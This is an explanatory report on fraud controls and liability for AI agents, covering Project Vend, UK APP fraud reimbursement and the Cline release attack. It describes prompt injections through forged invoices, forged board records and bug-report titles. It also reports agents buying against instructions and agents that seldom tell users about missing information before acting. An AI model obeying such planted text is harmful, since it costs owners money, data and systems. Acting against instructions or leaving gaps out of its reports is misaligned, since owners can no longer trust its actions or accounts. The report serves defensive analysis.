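Anthropic has tried having one model manage another in a real but very small business. In Project Vend, which it ran with Andon Labs, a Claude model called Claudius operated a shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius gave away too much, often because customers talked it into discounts. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it added a second Claude model, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to keep Claudius focused on profit.

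Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credits rose. Anthropic doubted that the supervisor had helped the business overall. Seymour Cash had the power to refuse and instructions to protect profits, so its main weakness was a lack of independence. It was a model of the same family as Claudius, and it received customers' requests through Claudius, the agent it was supposed to supervise.

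The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, where a reporter forged records of a board meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended the chief executive's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash, which eventually accepted the news, and everything in the shop became free. As in Baltimore, the second reviewer relied on the same forged documents as the first. A call to a real board member would have exposed the forgery.

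These were informal trials of models that Anthropic has since replaced, and neither trial ran an unsupervised shop at the same time for comparison. Newer models may be harder to fool, but even a better model would need some way to check what the real board had decided.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) requires approvals to come from a trusted device outside the agent's control, because an agent that can operate the approval channel can approve its own actions without a second party.

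### What the extra check costs

A second reviewer also stops some honest payments. If the agent's existing checks and the second model each wrongly stop 1% of the 600 monthly payments, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop about 12 honest payments a month instead of six. At £2.50 of staff time per phone call, the six extra calls cost £15 a month.

The owner can keep that number down by using the second model to decide which payments need a call, and letting the person who calls make the final decision on a changed account. That person needs the supplier's phone number from the company's records, the authority to leave the bill unpaid, and an assurance that nobody will blame them for making a genuine supplier wait a day.

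## Who bears the loss, and does liability improve the controls?

A reviewer has more reason to stop a fraudulent payment if letting it through is expensive. Since October 7, 2024, UK regulators have applied this idea by making banks refund most victims of APP fraud. Fraud has fallen since then, probably in part because of the rule. But the regulators had human victims in mind, and it is unclear who would pay if a fraudster deceived a customer's AI agent instead.

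### The UK reimbursement rule

Refunds used to depend on the victim's bank. Many large banks followed a voluntary code from 2019, and in 2023 they refunded 68% of what their customers lost to APP fraud. Most firms outside the code refunded far less, 17% on average, according to Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rule for the Payment Systems Regulator. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, even if it had opened the fraudster's account.

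Under the new rule, a refund works as follows.

1. The victim reports the fraud to the bank that sent the payment, within 13 months.
2. That bank assesses the claim and normally refunds the victim within five business days, up to £85,000. It may pause the clock to gather information, and it may deduct up to £100.
3. The bank that received the payment covers half of the refund.

If a person fell for the £640 invoice fraud and the bank made no deduction, each bank would pay £320.

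The rule protects individuals, small charities and microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million). It excludes payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and disputes about the quality of goods. A bank can also refuse a claim from a customer who took too little care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the fraud harder to resist.

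The rule made the biggest difference to receiving banks. Suppose a receiving bank could prevent £1 million of fraud a year by checking new accounts more carefully. Before the rule, this would have saved the bank almost nothing. If banks now refund 65% of losses and the receiving bank pays half of each refund, it saves £325,000 a year. The bank would therefore gain if the checks cost £300,000 a year but lose money if they cost £400,000, even though they would still prevent £1 million of fraud, because victims and sending banks would get the rest of the benefit.

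### A 21% fall in fraud

Frontier Economics collected mandatory data from 23 payment firms that together handle 95% of Faster Payments, and also used interviews and a voluntary survey. It dated each fraud by when the victim paid, not when they complained. To compare earlier and later months fairly, it counted only losses that victims reported within six months.

The evaluation compared the period from April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule. It treated the months in between as a transition, because firms already knew what was coming and may have started preparing. A regression then estimated the change:

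monthly fraud = *a* + *b*₁ × transition + *b*₂ × after the rule + summer effects + unexplained variation

"Transition" and "after the rule" equal 1 in the months they describe and 0 otherwise, so *b*₂ is the average change from 2023 after adjusting for the usual summer peak. The estimated fall was £6.1 million a month (21%), or £73 million a year. Other reasonable choices about the transition period and the summer peak gave estimates from £5.5 million to £7.7 million a month.

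| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Fraudulent payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Average fraudulent payment | £779 | £749 |
| Share of losses that banks refunded | 54% | 65% |

After falling, the number of fraudulent payments rose to 44,600 in June 2025, above its 2023 peak, mostly because of small purchase scams. Some firms reported that fraudsters were asking victims for several small payments instead of one large one to avoid setting off alarms.

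The Payment Systems Regulator gives a much higher refund rate of 97%, but that figure covers only claims within the rule's scope. The 65% is a share of nearly all confirmed losses, including many that the rule excludes. On that measure, individual firms' rates ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they record claims differently.

Banks usually recover little of the stolen money. Sending firms recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and recovered something in 28% of them. Frontier Economics had no earlier figures to compare these with. Since most of each refund comes out of the banks' own funds, they save much more by preventing a fraud than by trying to recover the money afterwards.

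The evaluation estimated that fraud controls, claims handling and reporting cost an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. This estimate is based on figures from 17 firms, which had trouble separating the rule's costs from spending they would have done anyway. Total refunds did not change, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Subtracting the extra costs from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

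### Did the rule cause the fall?

Unlike the American laws on elder fraud, the UK rule took effect for everyone on the same day, so there was no comparison group. The regression shows that fraud was lower afterwards, but it can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the same period. The Payment Systems Regulator nevertheless attributes the whole £73 million to the policy, a stronger claim than the evaluation makes.

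In the same month, banks also gained the four-day hold and more firms had to introduce name checks. Frontier Economics did not evaluate either change separately. It argues that name checks had probably achieved most of their effect earlier, since the largest banks, which handled about 90% of transactions, already used them. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to holds. The rule may also have worked partly through holds, because a bank that has to pay for fraud has more reason to use them.

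The best evidence for the rule is that fraud rates fell most at the worst firms, as one would expect if liability worked, because those firms had the most to lose. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to the payments they handled, cut their rates by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut. The pattern was similar among sending firms, where the five worst cut their rates by 43% to 88%.

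Some of the pattern would probably have appeared anyway. A firm may have had an unusually high rate in 2023 partly through bad luck, such as one gang exploiting a weakness for a few months, and such firms tend to improve without any new policy. Firms with poor controls also had the easiest improvements left to make. But the interviews support the view that the rule had a real effect. At one firm outside the old code, the prospect of paying refunds led the chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls. The firm added new detection models, holds and clearer warnings, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Banks that already refunded most victims were more likely to say the rule had sped up existing plans.

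Late reporting also makes the reduction hard to measure. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months or more to discover the fraud, so the data omit many of the scams that began after the rule. If these fell as much as the others, the total reduction would be £91 million a year instead of £73 million, but nobody can check that yet. The last three months of the study have a similar problem. Victims who paid in September 2025 had only about three months to report the scam before the consultancy collected its data in December. Unless the analysis corrected for this, it overstates the fall.

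UK Finance's figures appear to contradict the evaluation, because they show APP fraud losses rising by 19% in 2025. But UK Finance counts losses when a bank closes the claim, so its 2025 total includes many frauds from earlier years. Frontier Economics points especially to investment scams, which come to light slowly. Even without investment scams, though, the value of UK Finance's claims was 21% higher in late 2025 than in late 2023, so investment scams can't be the whole explanation. Romance scams also come to light slowly, and small scams became more common during 2025. The gap is a reason to treat the 21% as provisional until later data arrive.

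The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule. More online payments and better AI tools for fraudsters might have pushed it up. On balance, the rule probably reduced the fraud it covers, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the evaluation can't show which controls were responsible.

### Fraud that moved elsewhere

Fraudsters can avoid the new controls by using payments the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on APP fraud payments sent abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Cases rose from 3,200 to 11,900. The £39 million increase in losses is more than half the size of the £73 million fall.

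Losses on payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years. This is weaker evidence of displacement, because these losses were already growing before regulators finalised the rule and fell slightly once it took effect. Many firms also include these scams in their main fraud figures, so adding the whole increase to the total would count some of it twice.

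Fraud between two accounts at the same bank, which the rule also excludes, rose from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025, though most of the increase was in smaller scams. Losses from unauthorised fraud, such as card theft, hardly changed.

Most of the people interviewed for the evaluation thought that fraudsters had moved at least some of their activity. Nobody can calculate how much, because nobody knows how much fraud abroad or through crypto would have grown without the rule. The rule could also have reduced some of that fraud, since a bank that gets better at spotting deceived customers may stop their payments abroad too. But some smaller firms said that work on APP fraud had taken staff away from other kinds of fraud.

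Frontier Economics therefore made another estimate, which added £18 million a year for falls in scams that victims hadn't yet reported and subtracted the full £39 million increase in fraud abroad. The result ranges from a net cost of £4 million a year to a net benefit of £8 million. The consultancy still thinks the true figure is probably positive, because fraud might otherwise have grown. The financial gain to the country as a whole seems to have been small or uncertain, while victims were clearly better off. The estimate excludes distress and the inconvenience to honest customers.

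### Did refunds make customers careless?

Insurance can make people take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. One payment firm complained that customers no longer had any reason to check a stranger selling expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace, because the bank would refund them. Consumer groups told Frontier Economics that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of widespread moral hazard.

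The data fit the consumer groups' view better. Repeat claims were already becoming more common before the rule, and the increase didn't speed up afterwards. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been careless, though one firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for this reason and others rejected none. The low overall rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because some banks find the standard hard to apply and there are no figures from before the rule.

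False claims may have increased. Firms confirmed that only 0.5% of claims by value were false, but suspected cases at the firms surveyed rose from 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter. One group of medium and large firms accounted for the whole increase, so it may not reflect a national trend.

However, only 24% of consumers surveyed in January 2025 had heard of the rule, and a refund they don't know about can't make people careless. Among people who had already received a refund, 53% were confident of getting one in future, compared with 25% of those who had never been victims. Carelessness could therefore grow as more people learn about the rule.

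An owner who expects the bank to refund losses might become less careful, for example by raising the agent's payment limit or turning off approval requests. The agent itself won't, unless someone tells it to take refunds into account. Any moral hazard is therefore likely to appear in the agent's settings, which are easier to inspect than a person's state of mind.

### When a fraudster deceives an agent in the UK

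If an agent pays the forged £640 invoice, the owner has two possible ways to get a refund under UK law, according to RUSI, but neither clearly applies.

The first covers unauthorized payments. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, which they can do in advance. The bank can argue that the owner consented by letting the agent pay invoices. The owner can reply that permission to pay a supplier doesn't extend to paying whoever hid an instruction in the supplier's invoice. The owner's case is stronger if the agent was only allowed to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts, and weaker if it had broad discretion over whom to pay.

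The second route is the reimbursement rule, which covers very small businesses because it counts a microenterprise as a consumer. However, the definition of an APP scam requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software. The owner could argue that a business can only be deceived through whoever acts for it, so if a forged invoice that fools a bookkeeper deceives the business, one that fools the bookkeeper's software does too. The rules don't settle whether that comparison holds.

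| If the payment counts as | Who normally bears the £640 loss |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized | The owner's bank |
| Authorized, and an APP scam | The two banks, £320 each if there is no deduction |
| Authorized, but not an APP scam | The owner |

The same payment can therefore cost the owner nothing or the full £640, depending on how a bank, an ombudsman or a court interprets wording written before agents could pay bills. This uncertainty weakens each party's incentive to install controls, because each can hope the loss will fall on someone else.

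### US and EU law

The United States has no general equivalent of the UK rule. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers can lose to unauthorized transfers, but it doesn't require a refund when a fraudster persuades a customer to send the money. Its regulations treat a transfer as authorized if the customer gave the person who made it a means of access, such as a card or password, and hasn't told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. A bank could argue that the same applies when a customer gives an agent a password, although the regulations refer to a "person" and don't mention software.

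The Act protects only consumers. State commercial law usually makes a payment binding on a business if its bank acted in good faith and followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. An American business whose agent paid the forged invoice would probably bear the loss.

EU law has the same basic rules as the UK's 2017 regulations, which put an EU directive into effect. It requires refunds for unauthorized payments but not, in general, for APP fraud, and it lets payers consent in advance. But it already makes banks liable in some cases for omitting a control. A bank in the euro area that fails to make a required name check must refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result.

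A regulation that EU negotiators agreed on in November 2025 goes further, though it will apply only after a transition period. Banks will have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. Online platforms will have to compensate banks for these refunds if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and didn't remove it. The refund rule for bank impersonation wouldn't cover an invoice forged in a supplier's name, whether a person or an AI agent paid it.

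### What Google's protocol records

Any of these rules would be easier to apply if everyone could establish what the owner had allowed. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction not to buy.

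Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol to help with such disputes. The version launched in September 2025 uses digitally signed records called mandates. One records what the user asked for and any limits, such as a maximum price. Another records the exact items and price, and the user signs it if present at the time of purchase. A third shows the payment network that an agent was involved. The signatures make it possible to detect whether a shop later changed the price or an agent's provider rewrote the instruction.

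Luitel argues in Fortune that a complete system would also need limits for each task, a check against those limits before every action, and a link between different companies' records. Without the check, a shop may accept an access token the user approved weeks ago, even though today's instruction prohibits buying anything.

Even perfect records wouldn't prevent the invoice fraud, since they could contain the false account number with a valid signature. They would help an investigator trace the number to its source, but the protocol doesn't specify who should bear the loss when a bad payment is recorded accurately.

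The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, has similar limits. It would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time, and would direct the government's standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify an agent's authority. It wouldn't expressly require one chain of evidence from the user's instruction through every company to the final payment.

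### Banks, developers and consumer groups

On paper, at least, some American banks make customers bear the loss. On November 24, 2026, Wells Fargo added a section on AI agents to the agreement that customers accept when they bank online. The section treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", as Faisal reported in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026). It also covers business accounts and makes customers responsible for monitoring their agents. The bank's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), presents the change as a clarification.

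American consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a court could still find that a particular payment was unauthorized despite the clause. Businesses have less protection from such terms. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks' policies on liability for agents are unfair to customers.

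Other banks were rewriting their terms to ban agents after finding them carrying out unauthorized activity in customers' accounts, as Barmann reported in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (2026). Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned customers in October about "rogue agents" and a "liability transfer". Banks have a fair point, because they didn't choose the agent, can't read its instructions and may be unable to tell it from the customer. But they also have a commercial interest, since several of the largest are building their own AI assistants while tightening the terms for everyone else's, as Colliander noted in *Bankerna* (2026).

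A group of banks including NatWest and Bank of America took a less restrictive approach in September by publishing principles for developing shopping agents. The banks warned that agents could increase scams, fraud and privacy breaches (Tuoi Tre News, *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026) and argued that the technology could outpace consumer protection (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, 2026).

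Google and Meta want to let shoppers use agents to choose and pay for products, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Google's protocol gives the other parties better evidence about such purchases, but no promise to cover losses. Developers can reasonably object to unlimited liability, because they don't control which accounts and permissions an owner gives an agent. Their objection is weaker when a simple, well-known attack defeats the model, because only they can retrain it.

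UK consumer groups defend refunds for human victims. In response to complaints about false claims, they point out that banks can pause the five-day deadline while they investigate. Their case for refunds would apply at least as well to an owner who never saw the forged invoice and whose agent made a payment that looked routine.

### Putting the loss where the controls are

A long-standing principle in law and economics is to place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. No single party fits that description when an agent makes a payment.

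| Party | Controls it can provide | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Payment limits, locked bank details, a call to the supplier | The receiving account's history, and any control over the model's training |
| Agent's developer | Resistance to planted text, reliable approval requests, complete logs | Knowledge of whether the supplier has changed banks |
| Owner's bank | Name checks, holds, unusual-payment alerts | The invoice and the owner's instructions |
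| Receiving bank | Checks on new accounts, freezing of mule accounts | The message that deceived the agent |

The UK experience supports making these parties pay. Receiving banks had most of the information about mule accounts for years but little financial reason to act on it, and the worst of them improved greatly once they had to cover half of each refund. The receiving bank's share would be the easiest part of the rule to extend to agents, since a mule account looks the same to that bank whether a person or an agent sends the money.

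Liability is harder to assign on the sending side. If the owner's bank must refund every payment by a deceived agent, it will pay for mistakes in software it didn't choose, and its cheapest response may be to ban agents. If the owner always pays, as under Wells Fargo's terms, the bank has little reason to offer name checks and holds that work with agents. If the developer always pays, one successful attack on a popular model could produce thousands of claims in a week, and only the largest companies could afford to pay them.

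Even the UK rule has drawn such complaints. Some payment firms warned that they might stop serving riskier customers, and one firm's yearly refunds rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of its revenue. Critics also object that the rule charges banks for fraud that starts elsewhere. APP fraud starts on online platforms in 69% of cases, which make up 30% of losses, and through calls or texts in 12% of cases, which make up 31% of losses. Frontier Economics didn't test whether making platforms and phone companies pay would work better. A similar objection for agents is that a rule aimed only at banks would give developers little financial reason to make their models harder to deceive.

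Splitting the loss among more parties would give each of them a reason to act, but a weaker one. In the earlier example, a receiving bank that paid a quarter of each refund instead of half would save £162,500 by preventing £1 million of fraud, so it would no longer buy the £300,000 check. There would also be more disputes about whose failure mattered, and these are expensive compared with a £640 loss.

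Liability could instead depend on whether each party used the controls available to it, much as it does in the EU for name checks. An owner who turned off a lock on suppliers' bank details would bear more of the loss, as would a bank that offered no name check for agents' payments, or a developer whose approval request displayed a false recipient. Such a rule rewards specific precautions and is fairer to a careful owner. But a party may install only the controls the rule lists, even after fraudsters have found a way around them. The UK's equal split avoids this problem because a bank that has to pay regardless of its precautions saves money with any control that reduces fraud, including ones no regulator has thought of.

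## Do these controls work for actions other than payments?

Two banks can split the loss from a fraudulent £640 payment because everyone agrees how much is missing and which account received it. An agent can also cause harm without making a payment, such as by leaking a document, deleting records, giving a stranger access to an account or releasing harmful software. People may not agree on how large those losses are, and the victim may not notice them for months.

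Several features make payments easier to control. A payment order includes an amount, which software can cap, and an account, whose owner a bank can check. The money leaves at a definite moment, so a bank can hold the payment before then. The two banks share a network and together can see both ends of the transfer. Victims usually notice missing money and report it, which helps banks identify mule accounts.

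| Action | Stated size | Named recipient | Clear moment | Who sees both sides | Does the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Amount | Account | Yes | The two banks together | Usually |
| Sending confidential data | Length, a poor guide to harm | Sometimes | Not always | Usually nobody | Often not |
| Deleting records | Number of records | None | Yes | The owner's own systems | When someone needs the record |
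| Changing account credentials | None | New email address or device | Yes | The service, which may not know who the real owner is | When the owner can't log in |
| Releasing software | Unknown in advance | Anyone who installs it | Publication, then each installation | The registry that distributes it | Sometimes |

### Sending confidential data

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies agents' actions by how reversible they are and sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Even good backups can't undo a leak, because an outsider has already seen the file.

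Leaked passwords are a partial exception, because their owner can make them useless. After a public leak of secrets, UK Ministry of Justice staff revoked a token, destroyed a service account and checked for unexpected use, according to the ministry's log (2025). But the owner has to know about the leak, and may not notice it because copying a password leaves the original in place. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) describes a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who left dozens of the agency's credentials on a public website for almost six months. CISA learned of the leak from KrebsOnSecurity.

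Limiting how much data an agent can send helps less than limiting the size of payments, since leaking one password can do more harm than leaking a thousand product descriptions. It can also be hard to tell when an agent is sending data, because an agent that only opens a web page can leak data by including it in the address it requests.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks to see which actions different approval rules would have interrupted. A rule that required approval before the agent changed or sent anything would have interrupted 18 of 29 harmful actions. A rule that also treated web visits as possible disclosures once the agent had read other data would have interrupted all 29. Over 1,209 honest runs, the simpler rule produced 1,895 approval requests, and the broader rule produced only nine more. But both rules produced about 1.6 requests per run, enough to cause approval fatigue.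 Nobody answered the requests in the replay, so it doesn't show how many leaks a person would have stopped.

The best person to check a disclosure is someone who knows what the data contains and whether the recipient should have it, usually a colleague or the data's owner. The recipient's email provider is less useful here than a receiving bank is for payments, because it doesn't know what the sender meant to share. Holding every message would defeat the purpose of a support agent that answers in seconds. A business could hold only confidential material going to a new outside address, if its software tracks where data came from.

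### Deleting records

A delete tool can make deletions recoverable by hiding the record from ordinary use and leaving separate software to erase it after a set period, such as 30 days. The agent can't shorten the period or erase the hidden records itself. In the earlier example of an attacker who persuades an agent to delete a document and then its only archive, the owner could get both back. Keeping old versions of changed records would also have helped against TrendAI's attack, in which the agent encrypted customers' email addresses.

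This works like a hold, but the agent's task continues without interrupting anyone, and the first person who needs a missing record can ask for it back. The recovery period has to be longer than the gap between uses, so 30 days won't protect a file that the accountant opens once a quarter. The business also pays for extra storage and keeps personal data for longer, which a customer who asked for its removal might not want.

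Restoring a record can cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring the saved copy of a file erased any edits a person had made after the agent's. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also destroyed a row someone had added since. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have missed the loss.

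The owner shouldn't count on the agent to report a doubtful deletion. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools showed them only part of the relevant information. The agents acted more readily when the action was reversible. In one version of the test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the missing information in at most half of the cases where they acted. Software, not the agent, should therefore send the owner the list of deletions. Few designs even offer recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes.

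Some deletions can't be made recoverable, and an owner may want to require approval for those instead. But the facts can change between an agent's proposal and its execution, a problem that *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies. Suppose an agent proposes on Monday to delete a file that nobody uses, and a colleague starts using it on Tuesday. If the owner approves the request on Wednesday, the software has to check again that the file is unused before deleting it. It shouldn't cancel the deletion over every change, though, since a new comment on the file may not matter.

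### Changing account credentials

A service can restore the old email address or password on a hijacked account, but it can't undo what the intruder read or sent. The best person to ask about a change is the real owner, contacted through details that were on file before the request.

Unlike Meta's planned fix for Instagram, a hold could help people who have lost access to their old email. Instagram would notify the old address at once and wait a day before accepting the new one, so that a real owner who still reads the old address could object. Honest users who are locked out would also have to wait, which is a nuisance for most people but expensive for a shop that takes its orders through Instagram.

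Changes that remove access usually shouldn't be delayed, because a thief who has a password can keep using it until it is changed. A sensible rule would hold changes that give someone new access but carry out revocations immediately, unless they would lock out the account's owner.

A changed email address can also be a warning sign, like a supplier's new bank account. In March 2026 an attacker took over an account belonging to the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used web software package, and published two malicious versions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found that the attacker had changed the account's email address. A rule that compared addresses between releases would have flagged both versions, along with 17 other changes in the packages he sampled. But the rule would miss an attacker who took over an account without changing its address.

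### Waiting before installing new software

Most programs rely on packages, which are software that other people write and share through public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Developers often let tools install new versions automatically, so an attacker who can publish one bad version can reach thousands of computers within hours. The registry can withdraw the version, but it can't remove the copies people have installed or undo any password theft that has already happened.

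Because the release is public, anyone can check it. Users can allow time for this by not installing any version until it has been available for some days, a practice developers call a dependency cooldown. Like the delay on South Korean crypto withdrawals, this hold comes after the harmful action, so no one has to suspect the release first. The wait is also little burden for most updates, since software applies it without staff time.

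Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish a total of 41 malicious releases. Half of the releases were online for 3.1 hours or less.

| Waiting period | Malicious releases kept out |
|---|---|
| One day | 36 of 41 |
| Seven days | 40 of 41 |

The five releases that stayed up for more than a day came from two of the incidents. The one release that a seven-day wait might not have blocked has no known removal time. Other counts also favor waiting, but less strongly. In work summarized by *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff found that eight of the ten attacks he examined lasted less than a week. Both sets include only attacks that somebody discovered and wrote about, so they leave out malicious code that is still undetected.

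A few hours can be long enough to do serious damage. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a malicious release of LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to language models. Users reported it after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked it 1 hour 12 minutes later. By then people and automated systems had downloaded it more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically, and it now suggests waiting three days before installing a new release.

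Adoption has been slow. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, an automatic update tool. It found 135 that adopted a waiting period in the ten months after Dependabot introduced the option, and most of them chose seven days. Another tool, pnpm, now waits one day by default, but installs a release newer than that if no older one fits. To get the protection measured in the table, an owner has to set pnpm's wait explicitly, which makes it strict.

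### Late fixes and free riders

The wait that keeps out malicious releases also delays security fixes. If attackers already know about the weakness, a seven-day wait gives them another week to exploit it. PyPI notes that Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, exempt security updates by default. That is sensible as long as someone other than the publisher decides what counts as a security update. Otherwise an attacker could label a malicious release as one.

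Rules that try to recognize suspicious releases can block fixes too. An optional pnpm rule refuses a version if the evidence of where it came from is weaker than it was for earlier versions. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages under this rule, 16 installs failed, 14 of them because of one genuine security fix from 2023. Its maintainer had published it by hand, as a thief with a stolen password would. He tried several variations of the rule, and none could distinguish a recent fix published by hand from an attack.

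The other main objection is that waiting works only if other people don't wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers. If all users waited a week and problems were discovered only after they harmed someone, the first victims would appear a week later and the wait would have achieved nothing.

The objection is weaker when automated scanners examine new releases without anyone installing them for real use, because scanners get the same head start however many people wait. But LiteLLM's users sent PyPI 13 reports, which suggests that victims or near-victims still contribute to discovery. The essay proposes moving the wait to the registry, which would hold each release for scanners and volunteers to check before offering it to the public. Debian, a free operating system, already makes packages wait two to ten days before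 they enter its "testing" version. A registry could also notify maintainers of every release of their project in the queue. They would recognize one they hadn't made, just as a supplier knows whether it has changed banks. The registry would still need a fast route for urgent fixes.

### The Cline release

An attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, shows what a short wait can prevent. In December 2025 its developers set up an agent running on Claude to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent could read the project's code and write to bug reports, but it could also run commands, so a bug report with a malicious title could make it run an attacker's code. The agent shared temporary storage with the software that published Cline's nightly releases, which gave an attacker a way to reach the publishing credentials.

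Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on January 1, 2026. Cline didn't act until February 9, when it removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan making the weakness public. It then tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

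The new version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the bad version by then. The bug-sorting agent is the most likely source of the token, but Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) doesn't say so for certain.

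A one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept version 2.3.0 off every computer that applied it. The wait would have worked even if nobody had installed the release, because a security company's scanner flagged it 14 minutes after publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The delay was in withdrawing the release. If downloads arrived at a steady rate and Cline had withdrawn it within an hour of that alert, there would have been about 600 downloads instead of 4,000.

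### Letting the agent draft and something else commit

Waiting periods protect the people who receive a harmful release. An agent's owner can also stop it from releasing anything by itself. In a draft-and-commit design, the agent prepares an action and a separate component, outside the agent's control, carries it out. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the code-hosting site uses this design for agents that maintain projects.

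1. The agent reads the project and drafts its changes, comments or bug reports. It has no permission to publish them.
2. When the agent finishes, other software removes any type of action the owner hasn't allowed and enforces limits, such as three proposed code changes per run.
3. The software checks the text for unwanted content and removes passwords and other secrets.
4. A separate job, which does have permission to write, publishes whatever is left.

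Checking an agent's steps together at the end can expose harm that no single step reveals. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a system failure by reading logs that contain a password, then posts a summary of them to a team chat. Each step is normal, but the message may reveal the password. Chen and colleagues' system makes changes on a private copy, holds outgoing messages, and records which data went into each message. In their tests, it stopped all 45 harmful workflows before any damage, while versions of existing defenses stopped 14. They chose the workflows and built the versions they compared, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

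The design suits file edits better than messages. *Kairos* (2026), a similar system, can let an agent keep working on a copy of a file while the real one stays unchanged. A message to another person can't be tried on a copy, so it has to wait, and so does an agent that needs the reply. A coding agent can therefore draft all day with almost no delay, but an agent negotiating a delivery date would have to stop at every email.

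The committing component also needs its own information, for the same reason a second reviewer does. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), the agent only proposes an action, and a trusted component collects the evidence for it from the systems responsible. Without such evidence, a harmful draft can pass. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes how Noma Labs researchers posted a bug report that led the agent to read a private project and publish its contents. The agent was using the draft-and-commit product. Software that looks for passwords may not flag ordinary private text. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, some configurations also publish drafts without human review.

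In May 2026, npm added a human check for software releases. Automated software can upload a version to a queue, but a maintainer has to approve it with a second proof of identity before anyone can install it, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). The approval takes a maintainer a few minutes, and it would stop an agent from publishing a bad version on its own. But it has to cover every route to publication. Cline told Khan that its production releases already required a maintainer's approval, but whoever held the leftover token could publish directly to npm without it.
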